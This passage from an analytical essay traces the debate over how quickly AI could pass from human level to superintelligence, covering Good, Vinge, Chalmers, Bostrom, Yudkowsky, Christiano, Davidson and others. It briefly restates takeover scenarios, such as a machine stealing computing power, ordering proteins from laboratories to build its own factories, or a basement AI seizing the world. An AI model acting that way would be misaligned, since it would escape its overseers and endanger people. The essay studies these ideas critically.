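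One line on the slide reads "Reasons for granting plausibility -- even likelihood -- to the hard takeoff scenario", but the slide does not list the reasons. Udell, who was in the audience, described the hard takeoff in *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) as near-instantaneous and cataclysmic, like the awakening of Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and reported no argument for it either.

### Fearing one and hoping for the other

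Vinge titled his next slide "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing". He thought the onset would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change, and that any warning signs would be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake. He imagined it as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an inadvertent marketing coup, or as the climax of an arms race. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff.

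Vinge thought banning research was futile, so he advised encouraging intelligence amplification. Researchers who had amplified their own minds might keep up with events as the runaway approached. He admitted that this might not slow the transition, though it could allow some "thoughtful consideration and control". His friend Mike Gannis had pressed a worry that Vinge himself had raised in 1993, about people's violent ancestry. In response, Vinge wanted the research to be public and its benefits widely shared.

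If the transition took less than 100 hours, the advice would help only people who had already amplified themselves, because a programme of brain research started when the transition began could not keep pace with it.

### Software that grows with the logarithm of hardware

In the same talk Vinge offered an explanation of why the Singularity might never happen. Perhaps, he suggested, the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If E is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware and k a constant,

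E = k log₁₀ H

A thousandfold improvement in hardware raises E by 3k, whatever H was before. If k = 1 and H starts at 10¹⁰, E starts at 10. The first thousandfold improvement raises E to 13, a gain of 30 per cent. The second raises it to 16, a gain of 23 per cent, and the third to 19, a gain of 19 per cent. If hardware doubles every two years, each of these steps takes 20 years, and E takes about 66 years to double from 10 to 20.

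Machines that designed hardware would speed this up, but not into an explosion. Suppose hardware improves at a rate proportional to E, starting from the same two-year doubling. Then

d(ln H)/dt = aE

where a is another constant. Since E is itself proportional to ln H, E grows by a steady percentage each year, here about 1.5 per cent, and doubles in 46 years. It never becomes infinite at a definite date, as Solomonoff's community does. Vinge expected even this much feedback to fail, because one of his symptoms of such a future was software too weak to support radical research on hardware. The others were the failure of large software projects and a demand for hardware that fell behind Moore's law. People would end up living with legacy software thousands of years deep.

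The rule is hard to test without a fixed scale for effectiveness. For many years chess programs gained a roughly constant number of rating points with each doubling of computer speed, which fits a logarithm, yet they went from weak amateurs to beating the world champion. Vinge did not think the rule was likely to hold. He called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and repeated this at the start of a later talk on how it might fail to happen. Summarising the talk in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand wrote that Vinge expected AIs to soar past human capacity "with shocking suddenness".

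### The worm and the hunters

In an interview from 31 March 2008, Vinge gave his reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously (transcript in Orban, 2024, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*). He described a hard takeoff as one where "it all happens in about a hundred hours or so", and found the prospect very scary. Most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought it very unlikely to happen so fast, but he found it less implausible than they did.

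His main reason was again the rise of humankind. This time he pointed to paleolithic hunters, who could learn new methods while other predators had to evolve them. The hunters must have seemed unnaturally fast to the local animals, and something smarter than us might have an equivalent advantage over us.

But this compares people who could already learn with animals that could not. It suggests how fast a superhuman machine might change the world once it existed, but not how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a superhuman one.

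Vinge's other reason was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the Internet in January 2003. He recalled that within about 20 minutes it had reached nearly all the machines it could infect. He thought that if a superhuman intelligence had a network to run on, the rest might happen "in an afternoon", though he said he was only calling this imaginable and not predicting it.

The worm spread so quickly because it was already finished and every copy was the same, so its speed is no guide to how fast a program could improve itself. But it is relevant to the ten years that Solomonoff had allowed for building copies, because a program that could take over existing computers would avoid most of that delay if they were powerful enough to run it.

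Vinge used both reasons again that June in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group trying different settings of its general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". In 1993 he had used almost the same words to describe Bear's fiction rather than a scenario of his own.

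Vinge still called a hard takeoff only a possibility. In the quoted passage, he meant that a hard takeoff, if one came, would probably result from intentional research. Gizmodo wrongly reported that he thought the Singularity would "probably" be a hard takeoff.

### Weeks, months and decades

In his introduction to the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, Glenn Zorpette described the Singularity as its believers imagine it, with machines going "from generation to generation in weeks or days". Good and Vinge had never given a length for the design cycle. Chalmers's 49 generations would take 49 weeks at one a week and seven weeks at one a day. Even seven weeks is about 12 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, so the cycles would also have to shrink to meet his figure.

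Hanson, who in 1998 had asked others to justify their figures, contributed an article on the economics of the Singularity that gave striking figures of his own. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that if a new transition resembled the last two, to farming and to industry, the economy would grow 60 to 250 times faster. He estimated that a world economy that doubled every 15 years would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but his multipliers give about three weeks to three months.

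Hanson had been working on this idea during the exchange with Vinge. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) dated the first version of his paper on growth modes to 11 September 1998 and admitted that it basically predicted a singularity within the next century. On 27 September 1998 he had also told the list that he had never denied one would happen. His complaint was that its proponents had not "clarified what it is or offered a coherent argument in favor of it". His forecast came from the pattern of past economies and did not require any machine to redesign itself quickly.

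In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still considered the rise of humankind the most recent comparable event, but thought the Cambrian explosion might be a better match for what was happening now. In the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. Vinge thought the coming era could see as much variety and change "in decades".

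## From 2010: philosophers and AI-risk writers rebuild the argument

In 1998 Hanson looked for a published analysis that supported explosive progress and found none he thought coherent. From 2010 philosophers and writers on AI risk tried to supply one. Most of them started from Good's 1965 paragraph and added premises he had left out, though they were usually more careful about the premises than about how long the process would take.

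### Chalmers's numbered argument

Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and published his paper the following year. He called a machine of at least average human intelligence *AI*, one more intelligent than any human *AI+*, and superintelligence *AI++*. In outline, he argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
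4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He added "absent defeaters" to every line. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and we should eventually be able to imitate it closely in software. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to manage it much faster. The other premises rest on the extendible method and the proportionality thesis, both introduced at the start.

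Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He took "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before too long" to mean the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s, with perhaps an extra century. He called these figures conservative and compared them with the dates Good and Vinge gave for the machine's arrival, which were 2000 and 2005 to 2030 respectively. He did not take a duration from either man.

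Hanson noticed that Chalmers's claim was much weaker than the one he had debated with Yudkowsky on the blog they had shared. In *When Is “Soon”?* he recalled that Yudkowsky favoured stories in which an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. Hanson wrote that Chalmers seemed to have been inspired by such stories but talked only about superintelligence "within centuries". Chalmers's four-line argument, even if accepted in full, gives no reason to expect growth as fast as in Yudkowsky's stories.

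### The premise Good left out

Good had assumed that if a machine can design a better machine, improvements will continue and add up to something enormous. Chalmers turned this into an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis. Let AI₀ be the maker of the first AI+ machine, AI₁, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If each machine can make a successor better than itself by the same ratio, the nth machine is δⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀. Reaching a hundred times AI₀'s intelligence takes log 100 / log δ generations, which gives the first section's 49 cycles when δ is 1.1. The thesis therefore has to hold for only a few dozen generations and one kind of machine.

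Chalmers admitted that the argument depends on how we measure intelligence. If successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133, each is 10 per cent better than the last. If we take logarithms of the same machines' scores, they become 2, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.12, and the percentage gains shrink. He answered that the scale has to agree with our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

He also offered a version without any general measure of intelligence. If programming ability is *self-amplifying*, meaning that better programmers can create proportionately better programmers, it should explode, along with any abilities closely enough related to it. This claim is easier to test than one about intelligence, but the explosion might produce superb programmers that are no better than we are at making peace.

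His evidence for proportionality was thin. He observed that Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also pointed out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. The example shows that design ability can have large effects, but not that the effects stay as large over dozens of generations.

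Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he considered it more likely that the process would stop because people or machines chose not to continue. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent the research, since a foreign power might then succeed first.

### A century would still count

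In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel defended the second step against a list of possible bottlenecks that the futurist Anders Sandberg had posted to the Extropians' mailing list. They timed this step from when a machine that understands its own design is good enough to work in an AI research laboratory until machines reach 100 or 1,000 times the human level.

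Loosemore and Goertzel credited Good with the view that a human-level machine would probably become far more than human "in a short space of time". That description fits his 1958 IBM lecture better than his 1965 paper. They were not much interested in speed themselves, and wrote that even a century-long rise in intelligence would be "an explosion of sorts".

They did illustrate how widely the pace might vary. If the first machine needed an expensive supercomputer and its owners moved slowly, its intelligence might take five years to double. If it ran on ordinary computers and its software was open to everyone, doubling might take two months. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so at a steady pace it would take 50 years in the first case and 20 months in the second.

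One of Sandberg's bottlenecks was the slowness of experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that research laboratories complain about the shortage and cost of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if we had reached the limits of both scientific talent and experimental speed at once, so the limit on experiments must still be some way off.

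This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't tell us how far away the limit is. Thorstad raises the same problem as the baby Newton's schooling, that the part nobody can speed up limits the whole. For research to go 1,000 times faster, waiting for experiments could take no more than a thousandth of the time research takes now. Experiments that cause only minor delays today would become the main constraint long before research reached that speed.

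They argued that a machine unable to improve its own software could still run it on faster hardware. The explosion would then be in speed alone, and Vinge called a thousandfold gain of that kind weak superhumanity. Somebody would also have to make the faster hardware.

### Fermi's pile

Good's comparison with a critical mass had been only a hint. Yudkowsky worked it out in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), though he insisted that he was not arguing from the analogy. He asked what *returns on cognitive reinvestment* a machine would get, meaning how much more thinking it could do after using its thinking to develop better algorithms or to get more or faster hardware.

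In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile. Whether a chain reaction would grow depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so his team inserted rods that absorb neutrons and drew the last one out a little at a time. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each pull, until Fermi predicted that the next pull would make it climb without stopping. The count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, and then he shut the pile down.

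Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not have grown without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Each neutron yields the same return in both cases, but one reaction grows 1,200 times faster because its neutrons arrive sooner. By the same reasoning, returns on reinvestment determine whether machine intelligence grows, and the delay before each return determines how quickly. Good and Chalmers had made arguments about the returns, but predicting a takeoff in hours also requires an argument about the delay.

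Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **A fizzle, with k below 1.** Each unit of progress takes exponentially more work than the last, so a machine that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the natural logarithm is 6.908. Adding this to the original work and trying again gives 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In his story, an artificial von Neumann does much less interesting work than the original because the easy discoveries have gone, and human beings remain cheaper to produce, as Bowden had joked in 1962. Life goes on much as before for centuries.
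- **Combustion, with k slightly above 1.** Machines join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and no single machine contributes much of the total. Growth speeds up smoothly as they become cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, whose predictions had the economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **An explosion, with prompt k far above 1.** A machine rewrites its own software or buys or steals computing power, and it can reinvest the gains at once without waiting for new chip factories. By the time the quick improvements run out, it can design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the proteins to order, and uses them to build tiny factories of its own.

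Yudkowsky gave no total time for the explosion. He specified a delay only at the laboratories, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours. A single order would take most of Vinge's 100 hours.

His main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. A machine could, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. In a footnote, he called the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It does count against the fizzle, at least up to our own level. But each gain it describes took millions of years, so it doesn't show that the delay between human-level AI and superintelligence would be short.

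Yudkowsky presented all this as an open problem. He quoted Sandberg's 2010 complaint that there was "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He recommended that people on each side write down their growth curves and say what past evidence would refute them.

### Brains and their surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created a widely used library for building neural networks, attacked the idea of a mind that grows by itself. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular situation. A brain works together with a body, an environment and a culture, and most of our abilities come from tools and knowledge left by other people. A person with a much better brain but the same surroundings would soon run into their limits, so improving the brain alone should achieve little, just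 as speeding up one part of a factory achieves little if the other parts stay slow.

Chimpanzees show that he went too far. Some have grown up in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, and none has learned engineering, so the limit must have been in the chimpanzees, not in their surroundings. His argument still holds against Yudkowsky's basement machine, which would have to learn most of what it knew from the outside world. It is weaker against a large population of machines. Loosemore and Goertzel pointed out that a laboratory could copy one expert machine many times and have an instant community of collaborators, and such a community would already have much of its culture.

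### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider audience. It quotes Good's paragraph, including the condition that the machine be docile. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The length of a takeoff determines which responses would be feasible.

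Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence was much more likely than a slow one. In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) reported that Bostrom expected the gap to last years rather than decades, and agreed. Goertzel expected it to be significantly shorter than the 16 years between Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the Singularity (2045).

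Bostrom's reasoning starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the design effort that people and machines apply, weighted by quality. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to make the machine one unit more intelligent. If optimisation power rises while recalcitrance stays low, intelligence grows explosively.

Nick Bostrom expected the effort put into improving an AI to rise for two reasons. A promising machine would attract people and money, and at some point, which he called the crossover, the machine would start to do most of the work of improving itself. From then on, each improvement would increase the effort available for the next.

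Thorstad reports what happened when Bostrom put numbers into a model of this kind. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An equation that reproduces the figures is

dI/dt = c(1 + I) / R

Here I is the machine's intelligence, which starts at 1, and R is recalcitrance. In the brackets, the 1 is the people's fixed effort and the I is the machine's own effort, so each contributes half at the start. The constant c is (ln 2)/18 per month, chosen so that people working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. Bostrom assumed that R equals 1/I, so the machine becomes easier to improve as its intelligence grows. The table changes only this assumption.

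| Recalcitrance as the machine improves | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes about a year in every case, but a thousandfold gain takes anywhere from a year and a half to two thousand years. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance, and nobody could tell from the first few months which row applied. In the top row, the machine reaches a thousand times its starting level only 19 hours before that level becomes infinite, so someone using this model could also truthfully describe the change as taking hours.

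Bostrom justified the top row with Moore's law. If a machine doubles in power every 18 months while the effort stays constant, each month's work produces a larger gain than the last, so recalcitrance falls. Thorstad replied that the effort did not stay constant. The research effort needed to keep chips improving on schedule grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

That correction weakens the model less than he supposed. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years made chips about three million times denser. If research effort grew only 18 times, the effort spent on each additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, so if intelligence rose in step with transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as he assumed, and intelligence in the model still reaches infinity in a finite time.

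Thorstad's other objection is more damaging. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubted that anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of transistors instead adds a fixed amount of intelligence, each such gain has taken more effort than the last. That would mean recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model gives no explosion.

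### Unused reserves

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low just when machines reached the human level. One was that they might have unused reserves. For example, a machine with human-level understanding could become much more capable by reading the whole Library of Congress, without any new design. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made a related argument about hardware in 2012. If the software arrives late, as Vinge had expected in 1993, there will already be a surplus of cheap computers to run it on, which they called a *computing overhang*. This gave a reason, missing from Good's argument, to expect the first step to be short.

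In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, one participant in the reading group asked why anyone would have a human-level machine that could read very fast but had not yet read most of the internet. Its builders would surely have used every easy source of improvement before it reached that level. These sources could also be used only once, so they might cause a sudden jump but could not sustain an explosion. Another commenter suggested that machines below human level might not be able to read at all, but admitted that the sudden appearance of reading would then need explaining.

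The language models of the 2020s support the objection about reading, because they gained much of their ability by processing vast amounts of text long before anyone could call them human-level. The objection is weaker for hardware, because the computers that train a large model can then run many copies of it, which creates some computing overhang whenever training ends.

Bostrom also suggested that "one key insight" might long elude programmers, and that once they found it, the machine might jump from below the human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this grossly implausible, given the slow, steady progress of AI research over sixty years and the many sides of human intelligence. Thorstad objected that Bostrom gave no evidence that such an insight exists. Good's critical size has the same weakness, and because it predicts that there will be no early signs,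 it is as hard to support as to refute.

### Is there a minimum time?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala drew on research into human expertise. He addressed an objection he found in several earlier writers, that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Uncertainty accumulates as we look further ahead, and extending a forecast slightly may take exponentially more computing and measurement.

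Sotala agreed that such limits exist but doubted that people are close to them. His best evidence was a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best volunteers, called "superforecasters", did better than professional intelligence analysts who could see classified information. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead. If amateurs can improve that much through good technique, a machine could presumably improve more.

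He concluded that we have no meaningful lower bound on how long a machine might take to become superhuman, and that it might become a major or even dominant actor within "mere days or weeks". He claimed only that this seems plausible. The lack of a known minimum reflects our ignorance and is just as compatible with a transition of twenty years.

His own material also suggests that some abilities take a minimum time to acquire. People become experts through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters get feedback quickly and are good at their job, while intelligence analysts, who may never learn whether they were right, are not good at theirs. A machine could practise mathematics millions of times a day, since it can check a proof immediately. But a forecast about events 300 days away takes 300 days to check, even for a machine. It could test itself on past events instead, which would help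 where the future resembles the past.

### Exponential effort and linear science

Chollet also argued that science is already a self-improving system. Its discoveries produce better instruments, computers and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress has been roughly linear. Thorstad supports this with figures from particular fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Hanson had suggested an explanation for this pattern in 1998, which was that people make the easiest improvements first. Thorstad adds that a machine would face the same shortage of easy improvements, however clever it was.

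Linear progress of this kind would rule out an endless explosion but could still allow a short, rapid one. Suppose scientific effort has been doubling every 20 years, and each doubling of the total work ever done yields the same amount of progress. Progress is then linear, as Chollet says. If machines suddenly multiplied the effort by a thousand, the first year would produce about a century's progress at the old rate, and the next 29 years would produce about another century's. If superintelligence were less than a century of ordinary research away, it would therefore arrive within the first year. These figures depend on a thousand times as many researchers doing a thousand times as much useful work, which they probably would not.

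Thorstad's central charge was that the believers had asserted a growth rate without supporting it. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years takes 20 years to produce one. Bostrom's argument needed much faster growth than that, sustained across many orders of magnitude. Thorstad recalled a 1960 paper in which a curve fitted to the world's population became infinite in 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but people later started having fewer children, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

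His arithmetic is a much stronger objection to Bostrom than to Chalmers, who allowed decades. Thorstad would still deny that intelligence has ever doubled every two years. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, he reports, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. Vinge's logarithmic rule from 2005 would predict this. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale, as Chalmers had warned. On the usual rating scale for chess, every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. To settle the matter, both sides would have to measure how much sooner a more capable machine produces its successor, rather than rely on the shape of a curve.

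Defenders writing since then mostly accept that ideas get harder to find, and ask how quickly this happens. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that software improvements alone could make progress accelerate even if hardware stayed fixed. That would avoid the limits on chips and factories, but not those on experiments that need computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a figure for the delays that Yudkowsky had left open. Software has the shortest delay, but training a new leading model still takes about three months, so the paper considers an extremely sudden explosion unlikely. Three months is about 22 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours. Ord's 2026 argument for a minimum cycle time supports the same conclusion.

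These defenders give estimates of months or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes machines compressing decades of technological development into years or months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted Good's paragraph in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and predicted a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

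*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes what six years of AI progress might amount to if they came all at once. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so six years at that rate would multiply it by a million. In one estimate, this would allow a thousand times as many machines, each thinking four times as fast, with the rest of the gain going to greater ability. Thirty thousand machines as good as the top human experts, each working at 30 times human speed, would become 30 million superintelligent ones working at 120 times human speed.

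### Who took what from Good and Vinge

The table sets out what each writer cited, which step the argument concerned and how long the writer said it would take.

| Author | Passage from Good or Vinge | Step | Duration given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers (2010) | Good's 1965 paragraph, without the condition that the machine be docile; Vinge's dates | Both | "Within decades" for each step, and perhaps "within years" |
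| Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) | Good's 1965 paragraph, without the condition | Second, from a human-level machine researcher | None; a century would count |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Good's intelligence explosion, including his 1970 paper | Both | "Fairly rapidly" |
| Yudkowsky (2013) | Good's 1965 paragraph, without the condition | Second | None |
| Bostrom (2014) | Good's 1965 paragraph, with the condition | Both | Probably minutes to days, or months to years |
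| Goertzel (2015) | A passage of Vinge on the limits of extrapolation, by way of an early essay of Yudkowsky's | Both | Much less than 16 years |
| Sotala (2016) | Takes the claim from Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Both | Days or weeks are plausible |
| Chollet (2017) | Good's 1965 paragraph | Argues against the second | None |
| Thorstad (2024) | Good's 1965 paragraph, up to "left far behind" | Argues against the second | None |
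| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Good's 1965 paragraph | Both | A decade of progress in a year or less |

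## From 2018: estimates of the gap drawn from data

Most of these durations came from judgement, or from models whose crucial number the writer had chosen. From 2018, several researchers tried to estimate the gap from measurable quantities, such as economic growth, the computing power used to train AI systems and the pace of AI research.

### Weaker machines first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would already transform the world, and the economy would grow almost as fast as with the better one.

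He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent today. The definition sets the order of the two doublings, but not the time between a human-level machine and a superintelligent one. A slow takeoff in this sense also brings faster progress in the early years, because weaker machines are already at work. Research might be moving so quickly when a human-level machine arrived that the first step beyond it took very little time.

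Christiano's definition has the advantage of being testable. If the economy first doubles within a single year in 2030, a slow takeoff would require an earlier doubling between 2026 and the end of 2029, so growth should already be climbing, but it isn't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. So either the one-year doubling will come after 2030, or the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's definition.

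Economic growth may be a poor measure, because firms can take years to reorganise around a new machine. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side of the old argument. He jokes that if AIs wipe out humanity, growth figures will still work as long as somebody can put a price on what the AIs make for themselves.

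### Davidson's model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a quantitative model of the gradual view. He assumed that AI abilities rise continuously with the computing power used in training and with the work people put into better algorithms. He wanted to know whether human-level AI would be "a bolt from the blue" or would follow years of machines that were nearly as capable.

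Davidson's model needs estimates of how much training would produce a machine able to do every job, how much less would be enough for a fifth of the jobs, and how quickly money, chips and algorithms increase effective compute. If a machine able to do every job needed ten thousand times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, getting from one to the other would take four years. In the model, machines that can do some of the jobs also help with the research, so effective compute grows faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code and ran Davidson's simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, lets readers change the assumptions.

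Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander, who reports these figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares the process to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

Only the last year falls between human-level AI and superintelligence, and the three years before it are the warning. Davidson's first step is therefore much shorter than the decades Chalmers allowed, even though Davidson belongs to the gradual side. Because his model assumes continuity, it could not have produced the sudden jump that Good's critical size implies. It estimates how long a gradual process would take, but cannot show whether the process will be gradual. Davidson sought criticism from people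 who disagreed about this, and he thanks both Christiano and Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements of his full *Takeoff speeds report*.

### How long machines took to pass us

A modern version of Good's series of animals, in which a baby Newton costs only slightly more than a baby, places a mouse, an ordinary person and Einstein on a single scale of intelligence. The two people may be so close together that an AI climbing steadily from the mouse would pass both in the same year. In *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, Alexander recalls that he found this argument convincing when he first heard it. He then looked at data from Katja Grace, whose research group AI Impacts had measured how long AI took to go from ordinary to top human performance in particular tasks.

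| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to superhuman | about 21 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at a rating of about 800 and the best human at 2,882. If programs had improved at a steady pace, they would have gained about 42 points a year. At that rate, they would have needed about 33 years to get from the level of an ordinary club player, rated around 1,500, to that of the world champion, so the gap in chess was not small.

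Go took less time, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the StarCraft programs that Korzekwa (2020) followed from 1998 to 2018 took less still. In StarCraft, a video game, a machine can also gain an advantage by issuing commands very quickly. The image-recognition result from AI Impacts (2020) covers the human range only up to the level of a trained person. The four tasks are too different to safely infer a trend from them.

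These records are still the best evidence we have on the first step, and they count against Good's "small percentage increase". They have two weaknesses as a forecast. No chess program helped to write a better one, so the records show the pace when people do all the work. Computing power also grew more slowly then. If it doubled every two years, it doubled about 24 times in the 49 years that chess took. Since 2010 the computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate 24 doublings take about 11 years.

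Cunningham and colleagues report a more recent comparison, in which Anthropic tested its Claude models against its own human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Models released in 2025 beat the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. In chess, a player who scored 64 per cent against an opponent would be rated 100 points higher. Mythos Preview did better than the typical researcher in the comparison but was far from unbeatable, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

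### What twice the money buys

Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one can now be roughly tested. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues find that across models the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Doubling the compute therefore corresponds to a gain of 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

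For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. Doubling the training compute would add little more than a quarter of that difference. If we take Good to have meant twice as many neurons, the result favours his claim slightly more. Designers usually double the data when they double the size of a network, which takes four times the compute and adds nine points.

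Forethought also measures progress by the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. In recent years, an advance of that size has taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or ten doublings, so one doubling produces a tenth of it. At tenfold growth a year, the full advance takes three years and a single doubling under four months.

So if Good was right about the cost, the first step would be very short, even before machines sped up the research. It is hard to believe that he was, because his claim would require a machine of ordinary ability and one that far surpasses Newton to be closer together on the index than two Claude models released little more than a year apart. But nobody has estimated where Newton would fall on the index, and an index of benchmark scores may not be able to measure ability like his.

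### When better software pays for the next improvement

For the second step, the two papers that Forethought published in 2025 replace Good's "unquestionably" with a number that researchers can try to measure. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Call it ρ. If S is the efficiency of the software and N is the total research so far, both equal to 1 at the start, then

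S = N^ρ

Suppose machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many machine researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/ρ) times as much research as the last one did, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so the time it takes is multiplied by

2^(1/ρ) / 2

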